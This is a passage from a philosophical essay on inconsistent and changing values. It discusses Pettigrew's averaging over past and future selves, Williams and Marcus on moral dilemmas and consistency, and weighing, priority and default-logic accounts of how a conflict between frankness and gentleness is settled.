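Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes up the problem partly because he had spent over a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends more than the life of a parent, but had seen those values reverse in friends who became parents. He also describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity, a choice he cannot reverse once he accepts. Fernando would like to accept, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

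Pettigrew proposes that a person in this position should choose as a group would, by taking a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. If she knows what each option will lead to, the value of option x is

V(x) = α₁U₁(x) + α₂U₂(x) + α₃U₃(x),

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the values that her past, present and future selves give to what x leads to, and the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. If she is uncertain, she calculates this average for each way things might turn out and weights the results by how likely she now thinks they are.

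Suppose that the nobleman was proud of the estates at fifteen, before he became a socialist, and that his values are as follows:

| | Give the land away | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| At fifteen | 2 | 5 |
| At twenty-five, when he chooses | 10 | 0 |
| At fifty | 0 | 8 |

With equal weights, giving the land away scores (2 + 10 + 0)/3 = 4, and keeping it scores (5 + 0 + 8)/3, or about 4.3, so he should keep it. If he gives the boy of fifteen no weight and divides it equally between the other two, giving the land away wins by 5 to 4. If he then shifts the weights slightly, to 0.4 for his present self and 0.6 for his older self, keeping it wins by 4.8 to 4. When the boy has no weight, he should give the land away only if his present self has more than 4/9 of the weight.

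He therefore can't apply the rule until he has chosen the weights. If he weights each self by how long it lasts, a brief period of socialism in his youth will count for little. If he gives more weight to selves that are closer to him now, that same period may determine the result. He might also want to give very little weight to a self whose ideals he despises, but then his present values would determine how much his other values count.

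The numbers must also be on a common scale. If we double both of the older man's numbers, they represent his preferences just as well. But with weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, keeping the land would then win by 8 to 5. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging the Earth's temperature using Celsius for one hemisphere and Fahrenheit for the other. He also argues that the rule can give different recommendations depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail that no further detail would matter to any of the person's past, present or future selves.

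### When the old values come back

In most of these cases, a person's values change once. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in what we value can be short-lived as well as long-lasting. A short-lived change raises a different problem, however, if the old values return. A second nobleman might be a socialist every winter in St Petersburg and a believer in the landed gentry every summer on his estate. Unlike Parfit's nobleman, who loses one value system and acquires another, he has a single value system throughout, since in January he is still disposed to value the estate when summer comes.

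The second nobleman can't sensibly tell his wife to think of him as dead when his ideals lapse, since they return every October. Parfit's story suggests that the first nobleman's wife may be unable to get released from her promise, because the young man she made it to is no longer there to release her. The second nobleman's wife can wait until winter and ask him. And if he asks for such promises in winter, he can ask for the opposite ones in summer. His socialist self does have an unfair advantage, because he can give the land away permanently in an afternoon, while his landlord self can only keep it until the next winter.

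Deferring to his later self doesn't help him either. In January he would defer to the landlord he will be in July, who would in turn defer to the socialist he will be the following January. He can't identify a last self to defer to unless he knows which season he will die in, and it would be strange if the date of his death settled who should have the land. Deferring to his earlier self fails for the same reason.

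The nobleman could still defer to one of his selves because it was better placed to judge. Hedden discusses a person who expects to be drunk tonight and to believe then that she can drive safely. She shouldn't adopt that belief now just because she will have it later. Hedden thinks we should defer to people we take to be experts, including ourselves at other times. This advice works just as well if she gets drunk every weekend. If the nobleman forgets each summer how the peasants live in winter, he should trust his winter judgement. Clara, however, knows the same things about music at home as with her friends.

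Hedden's main argument also applies to people who alternate, because it doesn't depend on whether the two selves take turns or one replaces the other. But his comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma has a different practical result in their case. Suppose the second nobleman makes a gift to the left every winter and to the right every summer. In each season, he values a gift to his own side at 2 and a gift to the other side at −2, and every gift costs him 1 because he draws on the same money all year. If he gives in both seasons, the year is worth 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 by either season's standards, whereas it would be worth 0 if he never gave.

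If a gift to his own side has no effect on what he does next season, it is always worth making, since it brings 2 and costs 1. But if he holds back this winter, he may be more willing to hold back in summer. By his winter standards, avoiding the summer gift would save him 3, because that gift does 2 in harm and costs 1. Leaving aside any effects after next season, it is therefore worth giving up a net gain of 1 now if doing so raises the probability that he holds back next season by more than 1/3. The man who changes once has no such opportunity at sixty, because he will never be left-wing again and so cannot return the favour. For the man who alternates, failing to hold back can therefore be irrational by Hedden's own standard, because another choice would have served his present values better.

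Bratman's advice about regret is unreliable here. If Clara keeps her recital ticket, she will be glad on Sunday if she is at home and sorry if she is with friends. But his point about coordination is even more important for her than for someone who changes once. Almost any long project, such as a book or a marriage, will span both of her contexts, and it will fail if she undoes at home what she did while out. Nagel's argument is also harder for her to resist than it is for the young socialist. He can dismiss his future ideals as corrupt, but Clara has no such complaint against a taste for loud music that she had yesterday and will have again tomorrow.

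Pettigrew's proposal suits her well, provided that the weights don't follow her around. Suppose she values the tickets like this:

| | Recital | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 8 | 3 |
| With friends | 2 | 8 |

If she always gives 0.7 of the weight to the context she is in, the recital scores higher at home, by 6.2 to 4.5, and the concert scores higher with friends, by 6.5 to 3.8. She takes both sets of values into account but still changes her mind every time she goes out. If she gives each context a fixed weight instead, she gets the same answer everywhere. With 0.6 for home, perhaps because she spends more time there, the recital scores higher, by 5.6 to 5. With equal weights, the concert does, by 5.5 to 5. Favoring nearer selves would just preserve the conflict here, though it might be defensible in someone whose values change once.

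It would be too much to demand that an agent make all her preferences agree with one another. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes an experiment in which students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and a job paying $36,500 with 5. Most chose the better-paid job. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the first job, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday. Kim takes results like this to show that people often construct their preferences for the decision in front of them. He argues that they can't be obliged to make their preferences cohere across every possible decision, because that would require considering every way the world might be, which nobody can do.

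Clara can't use this argument to excuse her dealings with the ticket seller, because she has only two contexts and two tickets to think about, and she knows how she feels about the tickets in both. She can stop paying him by making a decision about that Saturday and keeping to it both at home and with her friends, even if her taste still differs between the two.

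## When two dispositions are triggered at once

Clara can plan around her conflict because she never wants the recital and the concert at the same moment. The woman who is frank with friends and gentle with the grieving can't plan around hers on Wednesday, because both dispositions apply to a single reply. If she tells her grieving friend that he could have prevented the death, she will hurt him, and if she tells him that he couldn't have, she will deceive him.

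### Plato's thirsty man

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates claims that a single thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. He considers some apparent exceptions. A man can stand still while waving his arms, but one part of him is still and another is moving. A top can spin on one spot, but it is still with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its rim. An archer seems to push and pull his bow at the same time, but one hand pushes and the other pulls.

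Socrates applies this principle to people who are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. Their thirst draws them towards the drink while something else holds them back. Because these are opposites and concern the same drink at the same moment, he infers that they come from different parts of the soul, an appetite that wants the drink and a reasoning part that forbids it.

The inference depends on what counts as an opposite. Socrates's man wants to drink and wants *not* to drink. He can't satisfy both desires, but we can say that he has both without contradicting ourselves, just as we can say that he wrote "yes" and "no" on the same form. We would contradict ourselves if we said that he wanted to drink and that it was false that he wanted to drink, and we could escape that contradiction by saying that only part of him wanted to. Plato would reply that accepting and refusing are themselves opposite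 acts, like pulling and pushing. But his principle allows one thing to do opposites in different respects, and people often want a drink for one reason and refuse it for another. A man might want the water because it is cold and refuse it because it is dirty.

Plato seems to have accepted something like this for conflicting appetites. Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, points out that Plato lets the appetitive part conflict with itself without dividing it further. By Plato's own principle, such appetites can't be directed at the same object in the same respects.

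The woman's conflict resembles these conflicts within appetite. Her frankness responds to whether an answer would be true, and her gentleness to whether it would hurt. We can therefore describe her without contradicting ourselves or supposing that she has a frank part and a gentle part.

### Conflicts through logic and conflicts through the facts

Williams describes a man who is thirsty and lazy, and whose drinks are on the other side of the room. He wants a drink and he wants to stay in his chair, and these desires conflict only because he has to get up to reach the drinks. If someone brought him a glass, he could satisfy both. He might say that he wants both to stay in his chair and to get up, which sounds like wanting A and wanting not-A, but he wants to get up only as a way to get a drink.

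Williams says that a conflict like this is contingent, because it depends on facts that could have been different. A conflict is necessary if no possible situation would satisfy both sides. His example is a man who thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports, as such, and that he ought to go foxhunting, as such. Because foxhunting is a blood sport, no change in his circumstances would let him do both.

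Some conflicts that look necessary turn out to be contingent when we ask why the person holds each value. On Wednesday the woman seems to value both telling her friend the truth and not telling him, but she wants to keep it from him only because it would add to his suffering. If nobody could have prevented the death, an honest answer would have comforted him.

Williams allows that this treatment doesn't always work. An Australian may be torn between a snowy Christmas in Austria and the familiar heat of Christmas at home, and it is hard to say which fact would have to change for him to have both. In other cases, which Williams calls "ambivalence", the same feature attracts and repels someone. A man may enjoy a joke because it is cruel and disapprove of it for the same reason, so imagining the joke without the cruelty also removes what he enjoys. Philosophers also use "ambivalence" more broadly,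 for being divided between opposed valuations that one endorses. In that sense, the woman may be ambivalent even though her conflict is contingent.

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, asks whether every case of "I ought to" and "I ought not to" comes from separate considerations that the facts have brought into conflict. He thinks an exception would have to come from something like an authority that orders and forbids the same act without giving reasons. Like Williams, he doubts that such cases have much moral interest. They matter here because they are the clearest examples of inconsistency in an agent's values.

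### What survives a decision

Suppose a man believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that she is a Conservative. He then learns that none of that month's new ministers was a Conservative. At least one of his beliefs will tend to weaken, because to believe something is to believe that it is true, and he now knows that they can't both be true. But when a thirsty man who wants to stay seated realises that he can't drink without getting up, neither desire need weaken.

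Williams thinks that beliefs and desires also differ after a decision. If the first man decides that the politician was never a Conservative, he no longer believes that she was. If the thirsty man stays in his chair, he may still want a drink, and if he has lost the chance of one for good, his desire may return as regret. People can regret giving up beliefs too, as a father does when he accepts that his son has drowned. But we can explain the father's regret only by adding that he wanted his son to be alive, whereas wanting something is enough to explain why someone regrets missing it.

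In these respects, Williams argues that conflicts between obligations are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who thinks she ought to do each of two incompatible things doesn't usually assume that one of these thoughts is mistaken. After she acts, she may regret what she left undone, or try to make up for it, even though she is sure she acted for the best. Agamemnon killed his daughter so that a goddess would let his fleet sail to Troy. Williams thinks it would be glib to call him irrational for lying awake afterwards, even if he was convinced that his duty as a commander required it.

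R. M. Hare held that a person in such a conflict should revise one of her principles. The woman might replace "be frank with friends" with "be frank with friends unless they are grieving", much as we might redescribe her disposition if we followed Handfield and Bird's argument. Williams objects that she could then regret having started with too simple a principle, but could not regret having misled her friend. She would also never face the same conflict again. Revising the principle is sometimes the right lesson, but a person may instead learn to avoid such situations, and she has a reason to avoid them only if both obligations apply in them.

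McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replies that regret doesn't show that a person has failed to do something she ought to have done. Regret is appropriate whenever we lose something good or can't avoid something bad, so someone who takes the least bad option can regret having had no better one. Remorse, however, is appropriate only if one has done wrong. If we assume that the agent ought to feel remorse whatever she does, we have already assumed that she can't avoid doing wrong, which is the point in dispute.

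Williams anticipates part of this reply. A man who breaks a promise to act for the best may regret breaking it, and that regret depends on a moral thought about promises, not just on natural distress at someone's pain. But Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, notes that we may owe someone an apology for disappointing a legitimate expectation even when we did nothing wrong. Fives (2024) also argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone *should* regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated.

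These objections count against using regret to prove that the woman had two obligations, but much less against using it as evidence that she had two valuations. If she comforts her friend with a lie and is later sorry that she deceived him, she may be wrong to think she owed him the truth, but she evidently still values frankness. McConnell's explanation supports this, since on his account she regrets the loss of something good. We need to know what she regrets, though, because if she is sorry only that her friend didn't believe her, we can't tell from her regret whether she still values frankness.

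Williams adds that people can't escape moral conflicts the way they can escape conflicts between desires. Someone who keeps wanting incompatible things may decide to want less. This may impoverish his life, but he can do it while admitting that he did want both. If the woman thinks that her friends have a claim on her honesty, she can't become indifferent to their claim while still admitting that they have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argues in another essay that rationality requires us to think conflicts between beliefs can ultimately be eliminated, but doesn't require us to think this about ethical conflicts.

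### How a dilemma seems to produce a contradiction

If the woman really does have both obligations, a short argument seems to show that we contradict ourselves in saying so. Williams gives a version of it, and McConnell sets it out in seven lines. Applied to her, it runs as follows:

1. She ought to tell her friend the truth.
2. She ought to spare him further pain.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do each of these things, she ought to do both.
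5. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
6. She ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. It is not the case that she ought to do both (from 3 and 5).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so we have to reject an earlier line. Line 4 is an instance of what Williams calls the agglomeration principle, which lets us combine separate obligations into one. Line 5 applies the principle that "ought" implies "can".

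McConnell denies that lines 1 to 3 can all be true when "ought" means what a person ought to do all things considered and she didn't cause the conflict by doing wrong. If someone on the way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, comes across an accident, the need to help the victim overrides the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an older example from the *Republic*, in which Socrates says it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. McConnell adds that when we can't tell which of two obligations overrides the other, there may be an answer we don't know, just as a historian may not know which of two hypotheses is true.

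Other philosophers reject line 5. They argue that if "ought" always implied "can", a man could free himself from a debt by gambling away the money. They conclude that the woman ought to do both things even though she can't.

Williams accepts line 5 and rejects line 4. Nobody who understands the woman's situation thinks that she ought to do both, since that is impossible. She thinks that she ought to do *each*, and she can do either one. Many similar expressions don't combine in this way either. It may be prudent to make one investment and prudent to make another, but not prudent to make both. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams claims only that agglomeration for "ought" isn't self-evident and that we describe moral thought more realistically without it, not that these examples disprove it.

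Beirlaen thinks Williams gives up too much. Suppose Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to perform the alternative service, but in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, this follows only if we combine his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore suggests combining obligations only when someone can fulfil them together. Smith can perform alternative service without fighting, so his obligations combine, whereas the woman's do not.

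This restricted rule works only if we limit what else we infer. In standard deontic logic, if the woman ought to tell her friend the truth, then she ought to tell him the truth or sell her car. She also ought to spare him. She could fulfil both of these obligations by sparing him and selling her car, so the restricted rule combines them into an obligation to spare him and either tell him the truth or sell her car. Since she can't both spare him and tell him the truth, she can fulfil this combined obligation only if she sells her car. If we could also infer that she ought to do whatever fulfilling an obligation requires, her dilemma would oblige her to sell her car.

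Beirlaen's rules block this conclusion because they let us infer a new obligation only from what follows by logic, and logic doesn't prevent her from doing both. If she ought to tell the truth and also ought not to tell it, logic alone would support the inference, and the same reasoning would oblige her to do anything she could do without telling the truth. So what we can safely infer from a conflict depends on whether it is contingent or necessary.

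If we do allow inferences from the facts, we can derive a contradiction without line 4. The woman ought to spare her friend, and she can't do that if she tells him the truth, so she ought not to tell him. But by line 1 she ought to tell him. This is a contradiction if whatever she ought to do is permissible and nothing permissible is something she ought not to do. Williams doubts the inference from sparing him to not telling him, and thinks it hides the source of the conflict. Sayre-McCord reports that defenders of dilemmas usually deny that whatever we ought to do is permissible. They argue that some considerations may make an act a duty while independent considerations forbid it.

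Williams also rejects the argument that the woman's choice removes the obligation she doesn't fulfil. On that argument, if she spares her friend, she can no longer tell him the truth in that reply, so it is no longer true that she ought to. Williams answers that we could say the same of a man who breaks an appointment to go fishing. Once he has gone, he can't keep the appointment, but he may still have been obliged to, and we can still say that he ought to have kept it.

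Finally, when the woman asks someone "What ought I to do?", the answer can't be "both". Williams replies that this question asks for a decision, not for a list of the moral claims on her. One adviser might answer it by telling her to give the honest answer, and another by telling her to forget about morality and go to the cinema. So if she decides that she ought, in this sense, to be honest, she isn't denying that her friend also had a claim to be spared.

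This dispute is about obligations. The contradiction doesn't arise for values, because a person can value each of two things without valuing both together. The woman can value frankness and gentleness on Wednesday without valuing an impossible combination of the two. If her values are inconsistent, it must be in some other sense.

### Marcus's definition

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed such a sense for sets of rules in 1980. She modelled it on the consistency of statements, as McConnell explains in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988). A set of statements is consistent if all of them are true in some possible world, a complete way things could have been. Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there.

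Greenspan (1983) recounts Marcus's example of a doctor with two patients who need him equally. He ought to save each, but he can't save both. Greenspan stresses that, on Marcus's view, the doctor's dilemma is real and not mere uncertainty about which patient he ought to save, because his moral code requires him to save each of them.

There could be a world where no two patients ever need the same doctor at once, or where every hospital has enough doctors. The doctor could save every patient he ought to save in that world, so his rule is consistent by this definition, even though he can't fully obey it in our world. Williams's man who must avoid blood sports and go foxhunting has inconsistent rules, because he can't obey both in any world.

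Marcus asks whether the rules are *obeyable*, not whether people obey them. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette 2018) quotes her explanation that she wants to distinguish a person's own failure from circumstances that prevent them from meeting all their obligations. The same distinction is useful for dispositions. If the woman is too exhausted to be frank about the novel, her exhaustion masks one of her dispositions but doesn't bring them into conflict.

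We can extend the definition from rules to dispositions, and the philosopher Patricia Marino has adapted it to personal values. A set of dispositions is consistent if there is a possible world where, whenever several are triggered at once, the agent can act on all of them. The woman's dispositions are consistent by this definition, because in one possible world grieving friends never ask for her judgement, and in another they ask but the truth always comforts them. Her dispositions still count as consistent even if, in our world, half the friends who ask have just lost someone.

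Dispositions that have the same trigger, however, pose a problem. Suppose a man is disposed to tell his friends the truth when they ask for his judgement, and also to lie to them when they ask for it. In a world where nobody ever asks, these dispositions never conflict, so he too passes the test for consistency, even though they are directly opposed.

A dispute about conditional commands, which Williams discusses in *Problems of the Self*, suggests how to exclude this case. Michael Dummett had argued that a person can obey the command "If you go out, put your coat on" by staying in. Williams replies that some conditional instructions aren't like this. If a machine comes with an instruction for dealing with a certain fault, and the fault never occurs, the question of whether anyone followed the instruction doesn't arise. If we treat dispositions the same way, we can't learn from a world in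 which nobody asks for the man's judgement whether he could respond as both dispositions require. We should therefore consider only worlds in which every trigger occurs at some time. The man then fails, because whenever a friend asks, he would have to both tell the truth and lie. The woman still passes, because friends can ask when they aren't grieving, and people can grieve without asking her anything.

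### Is the definition too weak?

McConnell accepts that rules that produce dilemmas can be consistent in Marcus's sense, but doubts that this is much comfort. He considers a defence lawyer who must keep her clients' secrets and must also tell the court if a client commits perjury. She could do both in a world where clients never lied under oath, but knowing this doesn't help her decide what to do when a client does lie.

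McConnell suggests that philosophers who wanted to rule out dilemmas were worried that a moral theory that produces them isn't "uniquely action-guiding", rather than that it's inconsistent. Such a theory sometimes recommends two incompatible actions. McConnell says that a theory has internal harmony if it never recommends incompatible actions to a single agent, and social harmony if it never requires different people to do things they can't all do.

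A theory can have internal harmony without social harmony, which means it can give each person clear guidance that two people can't both follow. For example, if Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter the same kind of doll, the only shop in town has one left, and neither knows about the other, a utilitarian theory that judges actions by their foreseeable consequences may tell each of them to buy it. McConnell thinks that such cases don't threaten the logic of obligation as directly as a single person's dilemma does, because nobody can choose what both Sally and Frank do.

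Dividing the woman into parts, as Plato divides a person, might explain where her opposed impulses come from, but it wouldn't tell her what to say. If she had a frank part and a gentle part, each giving its own orders, her conflict would look like Sally and Frank's. Each part would have clear guidance, but neither would be choosing for both, and she would still have to give a single reply.

McConnell's objection shows that consistency isn't enough for guidance, but it doesn't show that Marcus has defined consistency wrongly. Two statements can be consistent with each other even if, given the facts, they can't both be true. The man's two beliefs about the minister were consistent, although a fact about the government that he didn't know meant they couldn't both be true. Marcus treats rules the same way. The lawyer also needs a way to decide which obligation prevails, but her rules could be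 consistent without providing one.

### Stricter tests

Payette describes two other definitions of consistency for rules. G. H. von Wright started from the idea that a rational lawmaker must intend people to be able to follow her rules. On his definition, a set of obligations is consistent if it is logically possible to fulfil them all together. Each permitted act must also be logically consistent with fulfilling all the obligations. Suppose a club requires its members to wear a tie at dinner but also permits them to dine without one. The members could obey by wearing ties, so the rules seem to satisfy Marcus's definition, but von Wright counts them as inconsistent.

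His test is no stricter than hers in the cases of the doctor and the woman, since "save this patient" and "save that patient" are logically consistent, and so are "tell him the truth" and "spare him pain". His test also has the same difficulty as hers when two dispositions share a trigger. "If a friend asks, tell the truth" and "if a friend asks, lie" are logically consistent because both are satisfied if no friend asks.

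C. L. Hamblin pictured an agent's possible futures as a branching tree, in which each step is either legal or illegal under the rules. She is in a *quandary* if every step open to her is illegal. The rules are totally free of quandaries if none of her possible futures contains one. They are strategically free of quandaries if she can avoid them all, but only by choosing the right course of action.

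Beirlaen's example of Mary illustrates the difference. She has promised one friend to be at the airport at seven and another to be at the gym at seven, so she will break a promise whatever she does. If we assume that only careless promising can cause such conflicts, the rule "keep your promises" is not totally free of quandaries, but it is strategically free of them, because she could have avoided this one by refusing the second friend.

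Payette combines these ideas by defining a set of rules as consistent if the world could be such that the rules stay in force and, at every later point, at least one next step violates none of them. Payette shows that this fits Marcus's definition. Payette also considers a weaker definition, which requires only one situation in which everyone could be sure of obeying the rules, but rejects it because it would count rules as consistent even if people could obey them only in that situation.

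Payette's definition still asks only for some possible way for the world to be, so the doctor passes. Hamblin's tests can give a different answer if we apply them to the futures open to an agent in this world. The table compares the results, supposing that the doctor is alone on duty and two patients will collapse at once:

| The agent must | Some possible world has no quandaries | Here, she can avoid them by choosing carefully | Here, no choice leads to one |
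|---|---|---|---|
| avoid all blood sports and go foxhunting | no | no | no |
| save every patient | yes | no | no |
| keep every promise | yes | yes | no |
| remain silent | yes | yes | yes |

McConnell imagines a theory that requires people only to be silent and celibate. He uses it to show that a theory can avoid conflicts between people if it demands very little. The same seems true of one person's values. Someone who cared only about being frank would have had no difficulty on Wednesday, but she would have been a worse friend to the man on Tuesday.

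The woman could perhaps avoid quandaries by staying away from bereaved friends. If her dispositions concern only how she treats the people she meets, that would make them strategically free of quandaries. But if her gentleness includes a disposition to visit people who have lost someone, staying away would conflict with it, and no plan would be certain to keep her out of quandaries.

These stricter results also depend on where she lives and whom she knows. Suppose another woman has the same dispositions but works in a hospice, where grieving people ask her hard questions every day. She will constantly be in quandaries, while the first woman may go years without one. If consistency is a feature of an agent's values alone, the two women must be equally consistent, as they are by Marcus's definition. Hamblin's tests, when applied to their actual lives, measure how well the women's values suit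 their surroundings.

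## How a simultaneous conflict is settled

On Wednesday the woman's grieving friend asks her whether he could have prevented the death, and she has to say something. We know that she is frank when a friend who isn't grieving asks for her judgement, and gentle when a grieving friend asks for nothing. This doesn't tell us what she will do when a grieving friend asks for her judgement.

Suppose that each disposition, when something triggers it, pushes her towards an answer with a fixed strength, and that she gives the answer with the stronger push behind it. Here are two possible versions of her:

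| | Frankness 3, gentleness 5 | Frankness 5, gentleness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asks and isn't grieving | frank, 3 to 0 | frank, 5 to 0 |
| A friend is grieving and doesn't ask | gentle, 5 to 0 | gentle, 3 to 0 |
| A grieving friend asks | gentle, 5 to 3 | frank, 5 to 3 |

Any two positive numbers would fit the first two rows, so we can't tell these two women apart by observing more Mondays and Tuesdays. We have to see how one of them answers a grieving friend's question.

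We could learn more by comparing each disposition with a third, such as her reluctance to miss the last train home, which might have a strength of 4. If she will miss the train to comfort a mourner but not to give a friend her opinion of his novel, her gentleness is stronger than 4 and her frankness is weaker, which fits only the first pair of numbers. But this predicts a gentle answer on Wednesday only if her frankness is as strong with a mourner as with a novelist, and we can't tell that from her choices about the train.

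### Duties under joint conditions

Logicians found a similar gap when they studied duties that hold only under certain conditions. *The Logic of Conditional Obligation* (van Fraassen, 1972) gives a standard account, in which O(A/C) means that A ought to be the case given C. Van Fraassen ranks the attainable outcomes by value. O(A/C) is true if some outcome with both A and C is better than every outcome with C but without A.

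Suppose that the outcomes open to the woman have these values:

| | She tells the truth | She says something comforting |
|---|---|---|
| He asks and isn't grieving | 10 | 4 |
| He is grieving and doesn't ask | 1 | 9 |
| He asks while grieving | 5 | 7 |

Given that he asks, she ought to tell the truth, because the best outcome with the truth has a value of 10 and the best without it has a value of 7. Given that he is grieving, she ought to comfort him, because the best outcome with comfort has a value of 9 and the best without it has a value of 5. Given both, she ought to comfort him, because the values are 7 with comfort and 5 without. If we swap the two numbers in the bottom row, she still has the first two duties, but she ought to tell the truth when both conditions hold. If both numbers are 6, she has neither duty in that case. So a duty given C₁ and a duty given C₂ don't entail any duty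 given C₁ and C₂ together.

This is true even if the two duties agree. A doctor may have a duty to prescribe a drug for one illness and a duty to prescribe the same drug for another, but the drug would kill a patient who had both illnesses.

Van Fraassen's own example is that we should answer questions truthfully, but not if a truthful answer will help a crime to succeed. He thinks every statement of a conditional duty carries a tacit "everything else being equal". To decide what to do, we should therefore consider our duties given everything we know will be true whatever we do. He adapts this rule from one that Rudolf Carnap proposed for probabilities. Under it, the woman should use the bottom row of the table on Wednesday, but she still has to work out the numbers in that row.

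His logic also rules out her having both a duty to tell the truth and a duty not to tell it, given the same facts. It can therefore express a verdict about what she should do, but not the opposed claims that Williams thought could remain after the verdict.

### Weighing

The obvious way to reach a verdict is to weigh the considerations against each other, as in the first table. Nair and Horty (2014) call this the weighing conception in *The Logic of Reasons* and note that many philosophers accept it. On this conception, in McConnell's case of the lunch appointment and the accident, the reason to help the victim outweighs the reason to keep the promise.

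If the woman gives honesty a weight of 3 and gentleness a weight of 5, she will be gentle on Wednesday, but a change in the stakes could change her answer. Suppose a faulty heater caused the death, her friend has the same heater in his daughter's bedroom, and she can't warn him without giving away the answer to his question. If the daughter's safety adds 4 to the case for honesty, honesty outweighs gentleness by 7 to 5, and she will tell him the truth. Or suppose he asks only whether his black tie is straight, and it isn't. The truth will hardly hurt him, so gentleness might count for 1 instead of 5, and she will tell him.

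When a weigher gives the gentle answer, her frankness has been triggered and then overridden. It still inclined her to tell the truth, so together with concern for the daughter it could have led her to a different answer. That inclination also explains why she might feel uneasy afterwards.

Nair and Horty point out that weighing reasons isn't enough, because we need to weigh them only when we can't act on all of them, and we may need to reason to find that out first. Before she weighs anything, the woman should ask whether some honest answer would hurt him very little. It would be wishful thinking to decide that she ought to be both honest and kind, and then infer that there must be a way to be both because "ought" implies "can".

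### Priorities and exceptions

Another method is to rank the considerations and follow the highest one that applies. John Horty has developed this idea using default logic, which computer scientists devised to handle rules with exceptions. A default is a rule that lets us infer a conclusion from a premise unless something defeats the inference, and Horty treats the premise as a reason for the conclusion.

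The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under one default, his being a Quaker supports the conclusion that he is a pacifist. Under another, his being a Republican supports the conclusion that he isn't. Together the defaults support two rival sets of conclusions, which logicians call extensions. If we give the Quaker default priority, only the extension in which he is a pacifist remains. A review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the Republican default as overridden.

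The woman's defaults might be "if a friend asks, tell him the truth" and "if a friend is grieving, spare him pain". If the second always takes priority, she will give the gentle answer on Wednesday and keep giving it, however much depends on the truth. She will not even warn her friend about the heater unless a further default about children in danger ranks higher still. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty also lets the priorities depend on default reasoning. If she were the man's doctor, for example, a further default might put frankness above gentleness.

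A third method is to write the exception into the disposition, so that she is disposed to be frank with friends *unless they are grieving*. Hare's advice to revise a principle after a conflict leads to this, and so does Handfield and Bird's argument, if it applies to her. She will again give the gentle answer, but this time nothing has overridden her frankness, because nothing triggered it. The three methods give the following predictions:

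| | His question about the death | The crooked tie | The heater | If she is gentle, her frankness was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | gentle | frank | frank | overridden |
| Fixed priority for gentleness | gentle | gentle | gentle | overridden |
| Exception for mourners | gentle | gentle | gentle | never triggered |

The tie is a problem for the simple exception. If grief switches off her frankness altogether, she has no inclination to tell him about his tie, and she will say he looks fine without any reluctance if that would please him even slightly. Most people who are gentle with mourners aren't like that. We could narrow the exception to cases where the truth would hurt badly, and then further to cases where nobody else is in danger. With enough conditions, her choices would match a weigher's, but we would probably have to work out each condition by weighing.

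Sometimes, though, a consideration does drop out instead of being outweighed. Nair and Horty use the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting a reason and undercutting it. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird. Someone who tells you that Tweety isn't a bird rebuts this by giving you an opposing reason. If they tell you instead that Eric can't tell birds from other things, they undercut your reason for believing him. You then have no reason to believe that Tweety is a bird, and no reason to believe the opposite either.

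The woman's reason to be frank could disappear in the same way. When a grieving man asks "Could I have done anything?", he may want comfort, not her judgement. If so, she has lost her reason for giving it, which was that a friend wanted to know. Her frankness was still triggered if its trigger is the question itself rather than a friend's wish to know. To tell whether her reason was undercut or overridden, we can imagine that the truth wouldn't hurt him. An overridden reason would then prevail, but an undercut one would still not support a frank answer.

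### When one consideration changes another

One consideration can also weaken or strengthen another without removing it. Suppose Eric and Susan are both looking at Tweety from a distance, and Eric says Tweety is a bird but Susan says it isn't. If you learn that Eric has poor eyesight, his word counts for less, perhaps so much less that you now believe Susan. If you learn instead that Susan's eyesight is especially good, her word counts for more and Eric's counts for as much as before. Nair and Horty refer here to Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher who defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

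Holism about reasons makes the train evidence much less useful. Suppose we have established that frankness counts for 3 with friends who aren't grieving, and gentleness for 5 with mourners who ask nothing. On Wednesday frankness counts for 3 + i, where i is the difference his grief makes to the value of an honest answer. If everyone else is telling him soothing things and he badly needs one friend he can believe, i might be 3, and frankness outweighs gentleness by 6 to 5. If he is too upset to take in what she says, i might be −2, and gentleness outweighs frankness by 5 to 1.

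If interaction is possible, we can't predict her answer until we have seen her in similar cases or understood why grief matters to her the way it does. When she is gentle instead of frank, her frankness has still been triggered, but with a different force than it had on Monday. Her reason to be frank is undercut if that force falls to zero, and overridden by gentleness if some force remains.

Dancy goes on to argue for particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles. Horty's 2007 paper applies default logic to this argument, and defaults give us some reason to resist it. "If a friend asks, tell him the truth" can be a general rule even though other rules sometimes undercut the reason it provides. So the woman may have general values even if the force of each one varies from case to case.

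### When neither answer ranks higher

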